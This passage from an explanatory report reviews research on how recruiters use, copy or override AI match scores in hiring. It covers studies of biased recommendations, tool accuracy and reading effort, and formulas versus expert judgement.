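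This account explains many of the disappointing results elsewhere. In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, highlighting the word "research" did not show whether the person was a professor, so participants still had to read the biography and decide. In Chen and colleagues' hiring task, the AI lacked the personality score, so its reasoning could be sensible and still lead to the wrong answer, and nothing in the text showed the error.

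A competing account is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. This would explain why people agreed with the AI more often when it gave reasoning than when it gave only a recommendation, which the effort of checking does not explain. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no information about the AI produced similar levels of trust to real ones. Schellingerhout's random explanations also fit this account, as does Chen and colleagues' finding that one paragraph of reasoning was as persuasive as three. The competition evaluators fit it too, since they complied more when they read a rationale but made no better decisions.

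Adding an explanation doesn't always make people rely on the AI more, though. The written maze directions did not increase over-reliance, and Zhang and colleagues' bar chart didn't make people switch to the AI more often. The gendered highlights made people follow the AI less. Plausibly, an explanation persuades people when it looks like good reasoning, and helps them when it also makes mistakes easy to see. A well-written rationale with a link to the evidence might therefore increase reliance on some errors while exposing others.

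A requirement summary could easily have this mixed result, because a wrong "met" is usually quicker to check than a wrong "not met". If people catch more of the software's errors when checking is easier, the summary should help recruiters spot candidates wrongly credited with a qualification, but do much less for qualified candidates wrongly marked down. If the summary also makes the software look competent, recruiters may reject more of those qualified candidates than they would with a letter grade alone.

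Recruiters may also see little benefit in checking, because they rarely find out when they have wrongly rejected someone. Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* describes research by Alex Chan, who found that people sometimes prefer not to see an explanation if it would make a decision harder or more uncomfortable. The Harvard Business School AI Institute warns that organizations may offer explanations that go unused. A recruiter with 250 applications can avoid the extra work, and any doubt about a rejection, by never opening the list.

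## Do reviewers follow scores too closely?

Recruiters can follow a match score too closely in three ways. They can copy it, as when a recruiter reads the whole résumé, leans towards rejection, and then interviews the candidate anyway because the grade is an A. They can read less, skimming the résumé because an A seems to have settled the matter. Or they can leave applications with low grades, such as a D, unopened and so form no opinion of those candidates.

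Each habit needs its own test. Researchers can detect copying by comparing people's decisions with and without a recommendation, and reduced reading by recording time, clicks or pages opened. To detect whether people leave applications unopened, researchers have to let participants ignore some candidates. Most experiments don't, because they show participants every candidate and ask for a choice.

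In the earlier example of a job with 250 applicants, the recruiter opened only the 60 applications graded A and interviewed 12 of those candidates. If an A means "interview" and any other grade means "reject", the recruiter agreed with the software on 202 of the 250 applicants, or 81%, because the 190 with lower grades were all rejected unread. Anyone watching the recruiter would still see frequent disagreement, because the recruiter rejected four out of five A candidates.

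### An experiment with biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people copy an AI's racial bias when they choose applicants for interview. The experiment had 528 participants and 16 occupations. Eight, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, pay more than $110,000 a year on average, and the other eight, such as housekeeper and usher, pay less than $35,000.

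In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people. Two candidates were White, and two were of one other race (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The researchers signalled race through names, all of them male, and membership of student or ethnic associations. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and the researchers used ratings from a separate group of people to choose four of similar quality for each job. The fifth candidate had experience in a different occupation. The researchers discarded 345 of the 2,300 rounds because the participant picked this candidate, and others because of an error in the recommendations. This left 1,526 rounds.

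Each recommendation was a green check mark or a red cross beside a candidate, with no letter or number. The researchers simulated the recommendations to control how biased they were. Neutral recommendations favoured one White candidate and one non-White candidate. Severely biased ones favoured both members of one group and neither member of the other. For the moderate level, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred White candidates for these jobs, then used those rates or reversed them. Every participant did one round without AI, then one neutral, one moderate and one severe round in random order.

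Participants picked three of the four qualified candidates, so they always chose more people from one group than from the other. The table shows how often they chose more White candidates.

| Whom the AI favoured | How often the AI favoured White candidates | Participants, high-paid jobs | Participants, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neither group | 50% | 49% | 54% |
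| White candidates, moderately | 74–77% | 75% | 70% |
| White candidates, severely | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Other candidates, moderately | 24–26% | 25% | 23% |
| Other candidates, severely | 0% | 9% | 14% |

The widely quoted figure of 90% applies to high-paid jobs and severely biased recommendations. The figure was similar in the other direction, with participants favouring non-White candidates 91% of the time when the AI did. When the AI was severely biased towards White candidates, participants moved 41 points from their unaided choices out of a possible 51, a reliance of about 0.8. When the bias was moderate, their preferences were close to the AI's on average, but this doesn't prove that they copied it in each round.

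Participants who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant still followed them in some conditions. Among those who called them poor, severe bias towards non-White candidates lowered the preference for White candidates in high-paid jobs by about 45 percentage points. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. They may have recognized the stereotypical bias but missed the opposite kind. HR Dive reported Wilson's view that people accept an AI's bias unless it is obvious.

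Some press reports call these participants recruiters, as does the headline of Norton's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (2026). The University of Washington (2025) described them only as "528 people". The researchers found these US residents through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and paid them $8.65 each. Asked about hiring or managing employees, 39% reported "a small amount of experience", the most common answer. Experience did not help predict their choices, which is some reason to expect similar behaviour from professionals. But the experiment wasn't designed to compare the two groups, and a person who once helped to hire a colleague has little in common with someone who screens résumés every day.

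Participants also took an implicit-association test, which measured how quickly they paired words or faces from two categories, race and social status. Those who took it before choosing candidates tended to make less stereotypical choices than those who took it afterwards, by about 13 percentage points. They favoured Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-paid jobs and Asian candidates less often for low-paid jobs.

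This result is weaker than it sounds. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the type of job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The analysis also found no clear evidence that the effect differed between biased and neutral recommendations, so the test may have changed which candidates people preferred without making them better at resisting the AI. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices.

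### When is agreement a mistake?

Agreeing with a recommendation is an error only if the recommendation was wrong or unfair. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so leaving out either Black candidate did not weaken the shortlist. When people can't choose between two candidates, using the AI's check mark to break the tie is no more careless than tossing a coin.

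If thousands of recruiters break ties with the same biased tool, the result is unfair because the same group loses each time. Participants had little chance to notice such a pattern, because each saw only one severely biased set of recommendations. The experiment is strong evidence that people pass on an AI's bias when they have no clear preference. It can't show how often they would accept a plainly worse candidate, because the AI never recommended the unqualified one.

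An experiment can measure whether reviewers follow scores too closely only if the task has right answers. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) gave online workers eight short biographies and asked them to pick the four people in a given occupation, such as four surgeons from a group of surgeons and physicians. Some workers saw recommendations from a neural network, a simpler model based on word counts, or the equivalent of a coin flip. The screen looked the same in all three cases and didn't show how accurate the system was.

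Working alone, people were right 52% to 61% of the time, depending on the occupation. With the word-count model's recommendations, they were right 66% to 75% of the time. The model alone was right 78% to 87% of the time, so people would have been right more often if they had followed every recommendation.

Participants also accepted 70% to 81% of the word-count model's wrong recommendations, compared with 50% to 66% of the neural network's. Peng and colleagues suggest that people find the simpler model's choices easier to understand. The simpler model may instead have made the kinds of mistake that people make. The two models' choices overlapped about equally with unaided human choices overall, but that comparison didn't separate out the models' errors.

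The coin flips are the most useful case for judging over-reliance, because their errors fell on easy and hard biographies alike. When looking for attorneys, people relied considerably on this random advice. They accepted 62% of the wrong coin flips, so they were right only 38% of the time when the coin was wrong. They were right 57% of the time overall, which implies that they were right about 75% of the time when the coin was right. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, leaving overall accuracy close to the 60% that people achieved alone.

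Peng and colleagues also measured gender bias. The word-count model identified male surgeons correctly 16 percentage points more often than female ones, and people who saw its recommendations had the same gap. Those working alone had a gap of 6 points, which could have been due to chance. People who saw coin flips had a gap of 13 points, so the model's bias may not explain all of the increase. People working alone favoured women when picking paralegals and teachers, but those who saw the neural network's recommendations did not.

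People can also correct unfair scores without noticing the bias. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) had 260 people review applicants' scores and let them edit the scores. Participants changed more scores when the scores were ethnically biased, but about 60% of those who saw biased scores did not report noticing the bias when asked. A recruiter may therefore raise one applicant's score and still trust the tool with the next applicant from the same group.

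### Does a better tool make recruiters read less?

Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions, because people make less effort when they expect the tool to be right. The argument begins with a mathematical model in which an applicant is either good or poor, and the software gives a score *s* between 0 and 1. The recruiter can accept what the score implies or spend effort *C* reading the application properly, which in the model always reveals whether the applicant is good. Reading is worthwhile only if the risk of error from trusting the score is greater than *C*.

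If half of all applicants are good, the odds that an applicant with score *s* is good are (*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)) to the power of (*a* − 1), where *a* is the software's precision. With a score of 0.7 and an *a* of 2, the odds are 2.3 to 1, so the applicant has a 70% chance of being good and trusting the score carries a 30% risk of error. If *a* is 3, the odds rise to 5.4 to 1 and the risk falls to 16%.

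Now suppose that *C* is 20%. When *a* is 2, the recruiter reads the application and always gets it right. When *a* is 3, the recruiter trusts the score and is wrong about such applicants 16% of the time. With near-perfect software, trusting the score would rarely cause an error, so the combined accuracy first falls and then rises as the software improves. Real recruiters make mistakes even when they read carefully, but Dell'Acqua assumed otherwise for simplicity and expects the same tension without that assumption.

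To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 résumés for a software engineering job, deciding whether each applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications came from an international survey of adults that included a mathematics test, so Dell'Acqua could check the recruiters' decisions against the applicants' test results.

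Recruiters worked either without help or with a tool that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. Dell'Acqua told them how accurate to expect the tool to be. They judged four résumés alone and eight with the tool, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 résumés, which they judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below add Dell'Acqua's estimated differences to the average for recruiters without a tool.

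| Tool | Followed the tool | Correct decisions | Accuracy including confidence (1–10) | Seconds per résumé | Clicks per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 7.1 | 20 | 8.1 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 7.4 | 30 | 8.7 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 7.2 | 19 | 8.2 |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 85% | 7.8 | 19 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate tool made about one percentage point more correct decisions than those with the 85% accurate tool, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was clearer, though still borderline, on the ten-point scale, which gives more credit for a correct decision when the recruiter is confident in it. This is thin evidence that a worse tool produces better decisions. The more striking result is that recruiters did not visibly benefit from a tool that was ten points more accurate.

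Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85% tool, but they did not open significantly more résumé sections. They seem to have examined the same information more closely.

Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each résumé as those with no tool, so "falling asleep" is not quite the right description. The 75% tool made people read for longer, perhaps because they knew it was often wrong and wanted to find its mistakes.

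Copying also cannot explain all the errors that recruiters made with the 85% tool. They got about 26 decisions in 100 wrong, while the tool got only about 15 wrong. Even if they had accepted all its mistakes, at least 11 of their errors must have come from overriding correct advice. A recruiter who copied every recommendation would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%.

The 75% tool raised experienced recruiters' share of correct decisions by about 3 points, and that of less experienced recruiters by less than half a point. The near-perfect tool helped less experienced recruiters more, with a gain of 17 points against 11 for experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when a tool makes many mistakes but hurts when it makes almost none.

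### Studies of people who hire for a living

No published study appears to have repeated Wilson and colleagues' experiment with working recruiters. In the largest related experiment, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI.

Official summaries of this experiment can seem to conflict. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that professionals were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair. The EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier reported that they "largely ignored AI advice". These can both be true, because someone who follows only one in five recommendations, whether fair or discriminatory, ignores most of the advice and is equally likely to follow either kind. The professionals' main failing would then be that they didn't distinguish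 good advice from bad, rather than that they followed advice too often. They can't have ignored it completely, since the fair AI reduced gender bias, though it didn't eliminate it.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (March 2026) is a field study of gender bias among recruiters at the job site Jobindex, who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. For each vacancy, a recruiter can check a list of AI recommendations and then search the database for more candidates, or skip the list and search directly. This makes the study more realistic than a forced choice, because recruiters can look for people the software left out. It also makes it harder to isolate the list's effect. Recruiters often decide whether to use the list based on a vacancy's industry and how hard it seems to fill, so the vacancies where they used it may differ from the rest.

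Between September and December 2025, Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals who used generative AI at work. Most said they alone made hiring decisions and AI handled only low-level tasks, but their descriptions of the work often suggested otherwise.

One senior recruiter used an AI agent to screen résumés and said she could "almost blindly" send the 15% it approved to an interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the outcome and the bot did only what she told it. Another recruiter called a screening tool a time-saving filter and saw no need to double-check the applicants it had rejected. One relied on the software's approvals and the other on its rejections, so neither would have disagreed with it often enough to notice its mistakes.

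Some of the AI's influence came before any score appeared. A director of recruitment said his team used AI to turn a conversation with the hiring manager into interview questions and a scoring guide. Once, the team didn't notice that the seventh item in the guide didn't belong, and candidates ended up in the wrong order. A recruiter could disagree with every AI recommendation and still judge people by criteria the AI had written. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" for this reason.

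AI summaries can have a similar effect. One recruiter passed AI summaries of interviews to the hiring manager and said people very rarely went back to the transcript. If a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, the manager will probably never see it. Another interviewee compared reading a résumé by hand to reading a book and preferred not to.

These are the recollections of 22 people, 19 of whom the researchers recruited by writing to 560 people on LinkedIn. The interviews don't establish how often the software was wrong, so they can't show how many good candidates recruiters missed because of it. A recruiter who chooses a filter's criteria and regularly tests the results can rightly feel in control without reading every application, but the recruiter who never double-checked had no test results to support that feeling. Practice also varied, and one interviewee did not trust AI to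 screen candidates at all.

### Warnings, training and deciding first

Most remedies that researchers have tested so far encourage people to check more. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tried this in *Check the box!* (2023) with 93 people, 90% of them full-time students. For each of two jobs, participants used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants. The dashboard contained three deliberate errors per job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it didn't recognize the academic title "Magister".

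Some participants read only a general description of the dashboard. Others also read a warning that similar systems make errors and an instruction to check all the relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

The warning about errors led people to check more on some measures. In the first task, people who were warned opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the group without a warning. They also rated their own decisions more highly (4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7). But they did not choose significantly better applicants. They picked an average of 4.4 of the five best applicants in both tasks, while the group without a warning picked 4.1 in the first and 4.5 in the second. The notice about responsibility had no clear effect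 on checking or choices.

Every group already averaged more than four correct choices out of five, so the warning could not have improved choices much. People who opened more pages about the candidates tended to choose better, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.49. That doesn't prove that checking improved their choices, because careful people may both check more and judge better.

Kupfer and colleagues also showed half the participants a single percentage for each applicant, much like a letter grade, and the other half separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The two groups chose almost equally well, with 4.2 and 4.3 correct applicants in the first task and 4.3 and 4.4 in the second. This result gives little support to the worry that a single grade encourages copying, although the study was too small to detect a modest effect and both groups could open the same details.

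Unlike the other experiments, this one let participants skip candidates' overview pages. They visited between seven and nine of these pages per task on average, which suggests that some people skipped some of the ten applicants. Kupfer and colleagues don't report whether the skipped applicants had low scores.

Training may work better than a warning if people experience the software's mistakes. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies of industrial process control in which participants who encountered system errors during training relied less on the system afterwards. Dell'Acqua's results show that relying less helps only when people reject recommendations that are wrong. A second reviewer may not help much either. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which crews followed faulty automation as readily as individuals did.

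They also suggest planting errors in the software and telling people when they miss one. An employer could add an invented application from a well-qualified person and give it a D. If nobody opens it, the problem is that recruiters ignore applications with low grades. If someone opens it for a few seconds and rejects it, they are probably reading too little. If they read it carefully and still reject it, they may be copying the grade, or they may disagree that the person is well qualified.

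Asking recruiters to decide before they see the score is a more direct defence against copying, because they have to form their own opinion first. Surati and colleagues favour a version in which recruiters also explain their reasoning before they see any AI content. The evidence for either is limited. Kupfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who read about the candidates before seeing an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions and felt more capable, but neither result shows that their decisions were more accurate. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, everyone decided first, and an AI's written reasoning still drew people towards its recommendation. Nobody saw the recommendation first, so the experiment can't show whether deciding beforehand helped.

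Correcting the software would address unfair recommendations at their source. When Wilson and colleagues' simulated AI favoured neither group, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. But an employer has to know about a bias before it can remove it, and recruiters who follow the tool closely are unlikely to discover one.

Having recruiters decide before they see the grades would also remove much of the time saving that employers buy these tools for. At two minutes each, 250 applications take more than eight hours to read. A faster compromise is to read a random sample of low-graded applications with the grades hidden, which takes 50 minutes for 25 of them. If one in five low-graded applicants is worth interviewing, a sample of 25 has a less than 1% chance of including none of them. If only one in 20 is, that chance is about 28%, so an employer would need several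 samples before concluding that recruiters can safely skip low-graded applications.

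## When do recruiters discount scores, and what does it cost?

A recruiter who interviews a candidate graded C before an available candidate graded A may be discounting the grade, or may have noticed something the software missed. A researcher needs to know how the people hired despite lower grades did in the job to tell which. The closest field evidence comes from companies that showed recruiters a coloured grade for each applicant and let them ignore it.

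### Overriding green, yellow and red

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that hire for the same kind of low-skilled service job, which the paper keeps confidential but compares to data entry, call-centre work or marking standardized tests. Applicants answered a long online questionnaire about their computer skills, personality, reasoning and responses to situations at work. A testing company had worked out which answers predicted later performance, and it graded 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The employers encouraged their hiring managers, whom the testing company called recruiters, to consider the colour but let them choose whomever they preferred.

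The data covered nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them made after the test was introduced. For this later period, the researchers also had records on 400,000 applicants and 445 managers. Their main outcome was tenure, meaning how long a new worker stayed. Half of the workers who had left did so within 99 days, even though their first several weeks were paid training.

The test contained useful information. Locations adopted it at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it, adjusting for location and hiring date. Testing lengthened tenure by just over 25%. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

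To measure overrides, the researchers looked at all the applicants one manager was considering at one location in one month. They counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant and left a yellow or green one unhired. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made:

exception rate = [Y × g + R × (g + y)] ÷ maximum possible exceptions

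Here Y and R are the numbers of yellow and red applicants hired, and g and y are the numbers of green and yellow applicants not hired. Suppose a manager has two vacancies and ten applicants, of whom five are green, three yellow and two red. If the manager hires one green and one yellow, the manager has passed over four greens for the yellow, which counts as four exceptions. The maximum is 16, because hiring both reds would mean passing over the other eight applicants for each red. The exception rate is 4 ÷ 16, or 25%. If the manager had hired a red instead of the yellow, the rate would have been 7 ÷ 16, or 44%.

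Managers' actual exception rate averaged 22%, so they often overrode the colours. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, one whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired workers who stayed about 6% less time. Hoffman and colleagues estimated that workers would stay about 15% longer at a company where every manager made few exceptions (the 10th percentile) than at one where every manager made many (the 90th percentile). For a worker who would otherwise stay 99 days, that is about two more weeks.

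Frequent overrides also reduced what employers gained from the test. The test lengthened tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average.

### Were the overrides mistakes?

A manager might override a colour because of private information, such as an impressive interview, or because of a bias or mistaken belief. Hoffman and colleagues found that the managers who overrode the test most often made hires who left sooner. If managers had overridden it only when they knew better, these managers would have been the best informed, and their hires should have stayed longer. Hoffman and colleagues therefore concluded that many overrides came from bias or error.

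The researchers tested several other explanations, including the possibility that some managers happened to face weak green applicants. To check this, they looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, although that estimate is imprecise. The result for reds is clearer. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer. These late hires may not represent everyone who was passed over, since a manager eventually chose them.

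Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. Six of the companies recorded output per hour, covering about a quarter of all hires. Managers who made more exceptions hired slightly less productive people, but the difference was not statistically significant. Output also hardly varied by colour, so a green grade helped predict how long people would stay but was little help in predicting how fast they would work. An employer that cared mainly about speed would have lost little by ignoring the grades.

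The data don't include job offers, which is their most important gap. If every green applicant turns a job down and the manager then hires a yellow, the records wrongly show an override. The results held when the researchers kept only pools with at least as many greens as hires, which makes it less likely that declined offers explain them, but doesn't rule it out.

The study compares managers who overrode the test more often with those who did so less often, so it doesn't show that employers should forbid overrides. Hoffman and colleagues warn that strict limits could demoralize managers and waste the knowledge of those with good reasons to disagree.

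The 15% is also a poor guide to letter grades. The testing company based its colours on how earlier workers had performed. A HiredScore grade measures how well a résumé matches a job description, and some common requirements, such as years of experience, barely predict performance. Discounting such a grade may do much less harm. The tested workers also repeated one task on their own, and the managers who hired them generally didn't supervise them. A manager hiring for a complex job on their own team may know more that justifies discounting a grade.

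### Do formulas predict better than experts?

Hoffman and colleagues' result fits a much older line of research on how people combine information. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, reviewed 17 studies that compared formulas with expert judgement. A formula might add up a candidate's test scores and interview ratings, using the same weights for everyone. The experts weighed similar information in their heads, sometimes after a group discussion. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with later outcomes.

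| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Academic grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's correlation with job performance is more than 50% higher, at 0.44 compared with 0.28. In the earlier exercise of guessing which of two employees performs better, the guess would be right about 65% of the time with a correlation of 0.44 and about 59% with 0.28.

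The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and in many of the studies they had more information than the formula used. According to Kuncel and colleagues, their main weakness was inconsistency. An assessor might give a lot of weight to one candidate's work history after a lively interview, and little to the next candidate's. Earlier research had found that a formula copying an expert's usual weights predicts better than the expert, because it applies them the same way every time. Experts could still predict better if their departures from the usual weights reflected real insight, but such insight typically added little or nothing.

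This evidence is limited to 25 samples, only two of which measured training. A formula fitted to one group also tends to do worse with another, so the researchers corrected for this in several ways. Under the strictest correction, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it never reversed. Before any correction, experts did better in only one of the 25 samples. In that sample of 38 students, faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with later results, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

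Sackett's team and its critics later disputed how far to adjust such correlations upwards, but their dispute doesn't directly affect these figures because Kuncel and colleagues did not make those adjustments. The size of the formula's advantage varies by field. In health and human behaviour, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies.

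The comparison is also about how information is combined, and a formula can't make up for poor information. The workplace studies mostly used interviews, ability tests and exercises that simulate the job, whereas a match score may be based only on a résumé. Not every match score comes from this kind of formula, either. Greenhouse applies fixed weights to a list of criteria, but Lever's Talent Fit uses a language model to make a holistic judgement, which may have some of the same inconsistency as a human one.

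### Why do professionals avoid formulas?

Few selection professionals let a formula make the final prediction. *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1987 survey of 163 psychologists who assessed job candidates. In that survey, 2.5% relied on a formula, 56% used judgement alone, and 42% looked at a formula's result and then decided for themselves. Recruiters who see a letter grade before deciding usually work like this last group.

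To find out why formulas remain unpopular, Neumann and colleagues surveyed 323 people who make or advise on such decisions and held two focus groups. The most common reasons were that people had no formula available or thought others in the organization would not accept one. Some did not turn their information into numbers, which a formula requires. Others did not believe the research, or thought mixing a formula with intuition gives the best decisions.

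The first of the two surveys had 93 participants, nearly all German, and about half belonged to a LinkedIn group for people interested in evidence-based hiring. Recruiters in general may be less willing to use formulas than these participants were.

Worrying about what others think may be a sensible response to incentives. Neumann and colleagues describe research by Nolan and colleagues in which standardized hiring made decision-makers worry about how others would see them, and therefore worry about losing professional status. A recruiter whose job is to judge people may not want a hiring manager to think a formula could do that job.

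### Explanation, training and control over the weights

Explaining why formulas work seems to help somewhat. Neumann and colleagues report that people who watched a short educational video used a formula more and made more accurate predictions. But in their own research, many participants who read a detailed explanation still misunderstood the difference between using a formula and using judgement. FM Magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions* describes an experiment which suggests that explaining an algorithm can also increase its use, especially in decisions about people. Almost 80% of the participants who asked for the algorithm's advice took it into account in some way. The main obstacle was getting them to ask, which recruiters don't need to do if their software displays a grade automatically.

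Telling people how their predictions turned out is less promising. In most of the studies Neumann and colleagues review, this feedback made predictions less accurate. One plausible reason is that people abandon a good rule after seeing it fail once, even though a rule that is right 80% of the time still fails in one case out of five.

Giving people more control makes them more willing to use a formula. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The autonomy-validity dilemma in mechanical prediction procedures*, in two experiments with 342 participants. People were more likely to use a formula they had designed than one they were given, but evidence was mixed on whether the formulas they designed predicted better than unaided judgement. Letting people adjust a formula's predictions within limits also increased its use, and the adjusted predictions were more accurate than unaided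 judgement.

Even a small amount of control may help. In an experiment by Niessen, Kausel and Neumann (*Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction*), people who turned information into numbers themselves felt more autonomy and were more willing to use the numbers than people who received someone else's.

Greenhouse's sliders offer this kind of control, while Dayforce fixes its factors. On this evidence, recruiters may well be more willing to use a score they have weighted themselves. Their weights need not make the score much less accurate. Kuncel and colleagues point out that a simple formula usually still works when its weights are somewhat wrong, and they suggest setting the weights by averaging the opinions of several experts.

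Because Greenhouse rescores applicants when the criteria change, a recruiter who has seen the results could keep adjusting the weight sliders until a favourite reached the top category. The score would then reflect the recruiter's preference while looking like an independent check. An employer could prevent this by setting the weights before applications arrive and recording any later change.

### Do recruiters who distrust a score ignore it?

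Psychologists disagree about how people generally respond to algorithms. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for their finding that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when human forecasters make mistakes too. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Both findings can be true, because someone may trust an algorithm at first and lose confidence after seeing it fail.

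Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, found both attitudes in the same group of people. They asked 694 French professionals who take part in hiring to compare two invented résumés for a human resources manager job, one that fitted the job description well and one that was less suitable. Some participants saw no recommendation. Others saw a recommendation for one of the two candidates, which came from either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm. Participants rated both candidates out of ten, ranked them and, if they had seen a recommendation, said how far they trusted it.

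| Recommendation | Trust in it (out of 9) | Suitable candidate's lead in ratings (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.54 |
| Human expert, favouring the suitable candidate | 7.1 | 0.76 |
| Human expert, favouring the other candidate | 6.9 | 0.32 |
| Algorithm, favouring the suitable candidate | 6.6 | 0.63 |
| Algorithm, favouring the other candidate | 6.5 | −0.20 |

Participants said they trusted the human expert more, but their ratings clearly changed only when the algorithm recommended the less suitable candidate. That recommendation moved the average by 0.74 points, enough to put the less suitable candidate ahead. 55% of participants ranked that person first, compared with 40% when the human expert made the same recommendation and 36% when there was no recommendation. Good recommendations from either source made no significant difference.

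Trust in the algorithm was almost the same whether its advice was good or bad. Its worst advice influenced these professionals most, although a survey would have suggested that they tended to discount the algorithm. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, too, people who called the recommendations poor still followed them in some conditions.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that participants may have assumed the algorithm had noticed something they had missed. That would have been easy to believe, because the résumés were fairly similar and more than a third of the people without a recommendation preferred the less suitable one. About 63% of participants had never used such a tool, and those who had used one trusted the algorithm less. Participants with more experience of recruitment seemed, if anything, more likely to follow the bad advice, although that result was borderline.

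The experiment covered one job and two candidates, so the exact percentages may not apply to other vacancies. The participants hadn't seen the algorithm succeed or fail. Recruiters who have watched a tool reject several good candidates may discount it in their decisions as well as in what they say.

### Using recommendations and then searching further

Many recruiters at the job site Jobindex follow the list only in part. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025 and found that recruiters skipped the list entirely for 37% of them.

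The researchers measured gender balance by dividing the share of women contacted by the share of men contacted. A ratio of 1 means that recruiters were equally likely to contact women and men in the CV database. A ratio of 0.8 means, for example, that they contacted 8% of the women and 10% of the men.

| Candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations, without human selection | 0.70 |
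| Contacted after a manual search alone | 0.81 |
| Contacted after checking the list and then searching | 0.85 |

All three ratios favour men, although the site had hidden candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters since 2021. The researchers suspect that the software learned from older decisions, made when recruiters could still see these details. Candidates whom recruiters selected from the list had a ratio of 0.79, and those the same recruiters then found by searching had a ratio of 0.88. The recruiters therefore corrected some of the software's imbalance, and their later searches were more balanced than those of recruiters who had skipped the list.

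Recruiters chose when to look at the list, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 does not prove that looking at it improved the search. The vacancies where they looked seem to have been different to begin with. Before any recruiter made a selection, the software's top recommendations had a slightly higher ratio for those vacancies (0.71) than across all vacancies (0.70). That may account for part of the gap.

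The ratios also compare the people contacted with everyone in the database, rather than with the people qualified for each job. Many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if recruiters treated every qualified candidate equally. But recruiters still contacted men at a higher rate than women in 74 of the 87 job categories. The exceptions included executive management, where the ratio was 1.39.

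Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs, so the study can't show whether employers missed good hires by skipping the list. The best available evidence is how candidates responded. Vacancies with more balanced lists received very slightly more positive replies, which gives no reason to think better balance made candidates less interested.

### When is an override justified?

Recruiters have the best reason to override a score when they know something relevant that it omits. For example, a recruiter who knows that the transit agency is about to switch to electric buses has a good reason to discount Ortiz's C, because Ortiz has experience with them. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, too, people decided more accurately when they knew a relevant fact that the AI lacked.

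Hoffman and colleagues also point to settings where human judgement adds information. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange found that managers' discretion in assessing performance can be valuable in a high-skilled service profession. Li and Agha found that expert reviewers of scientific proposals could detect signs of quality that were missing from CVs and other measurable facts.

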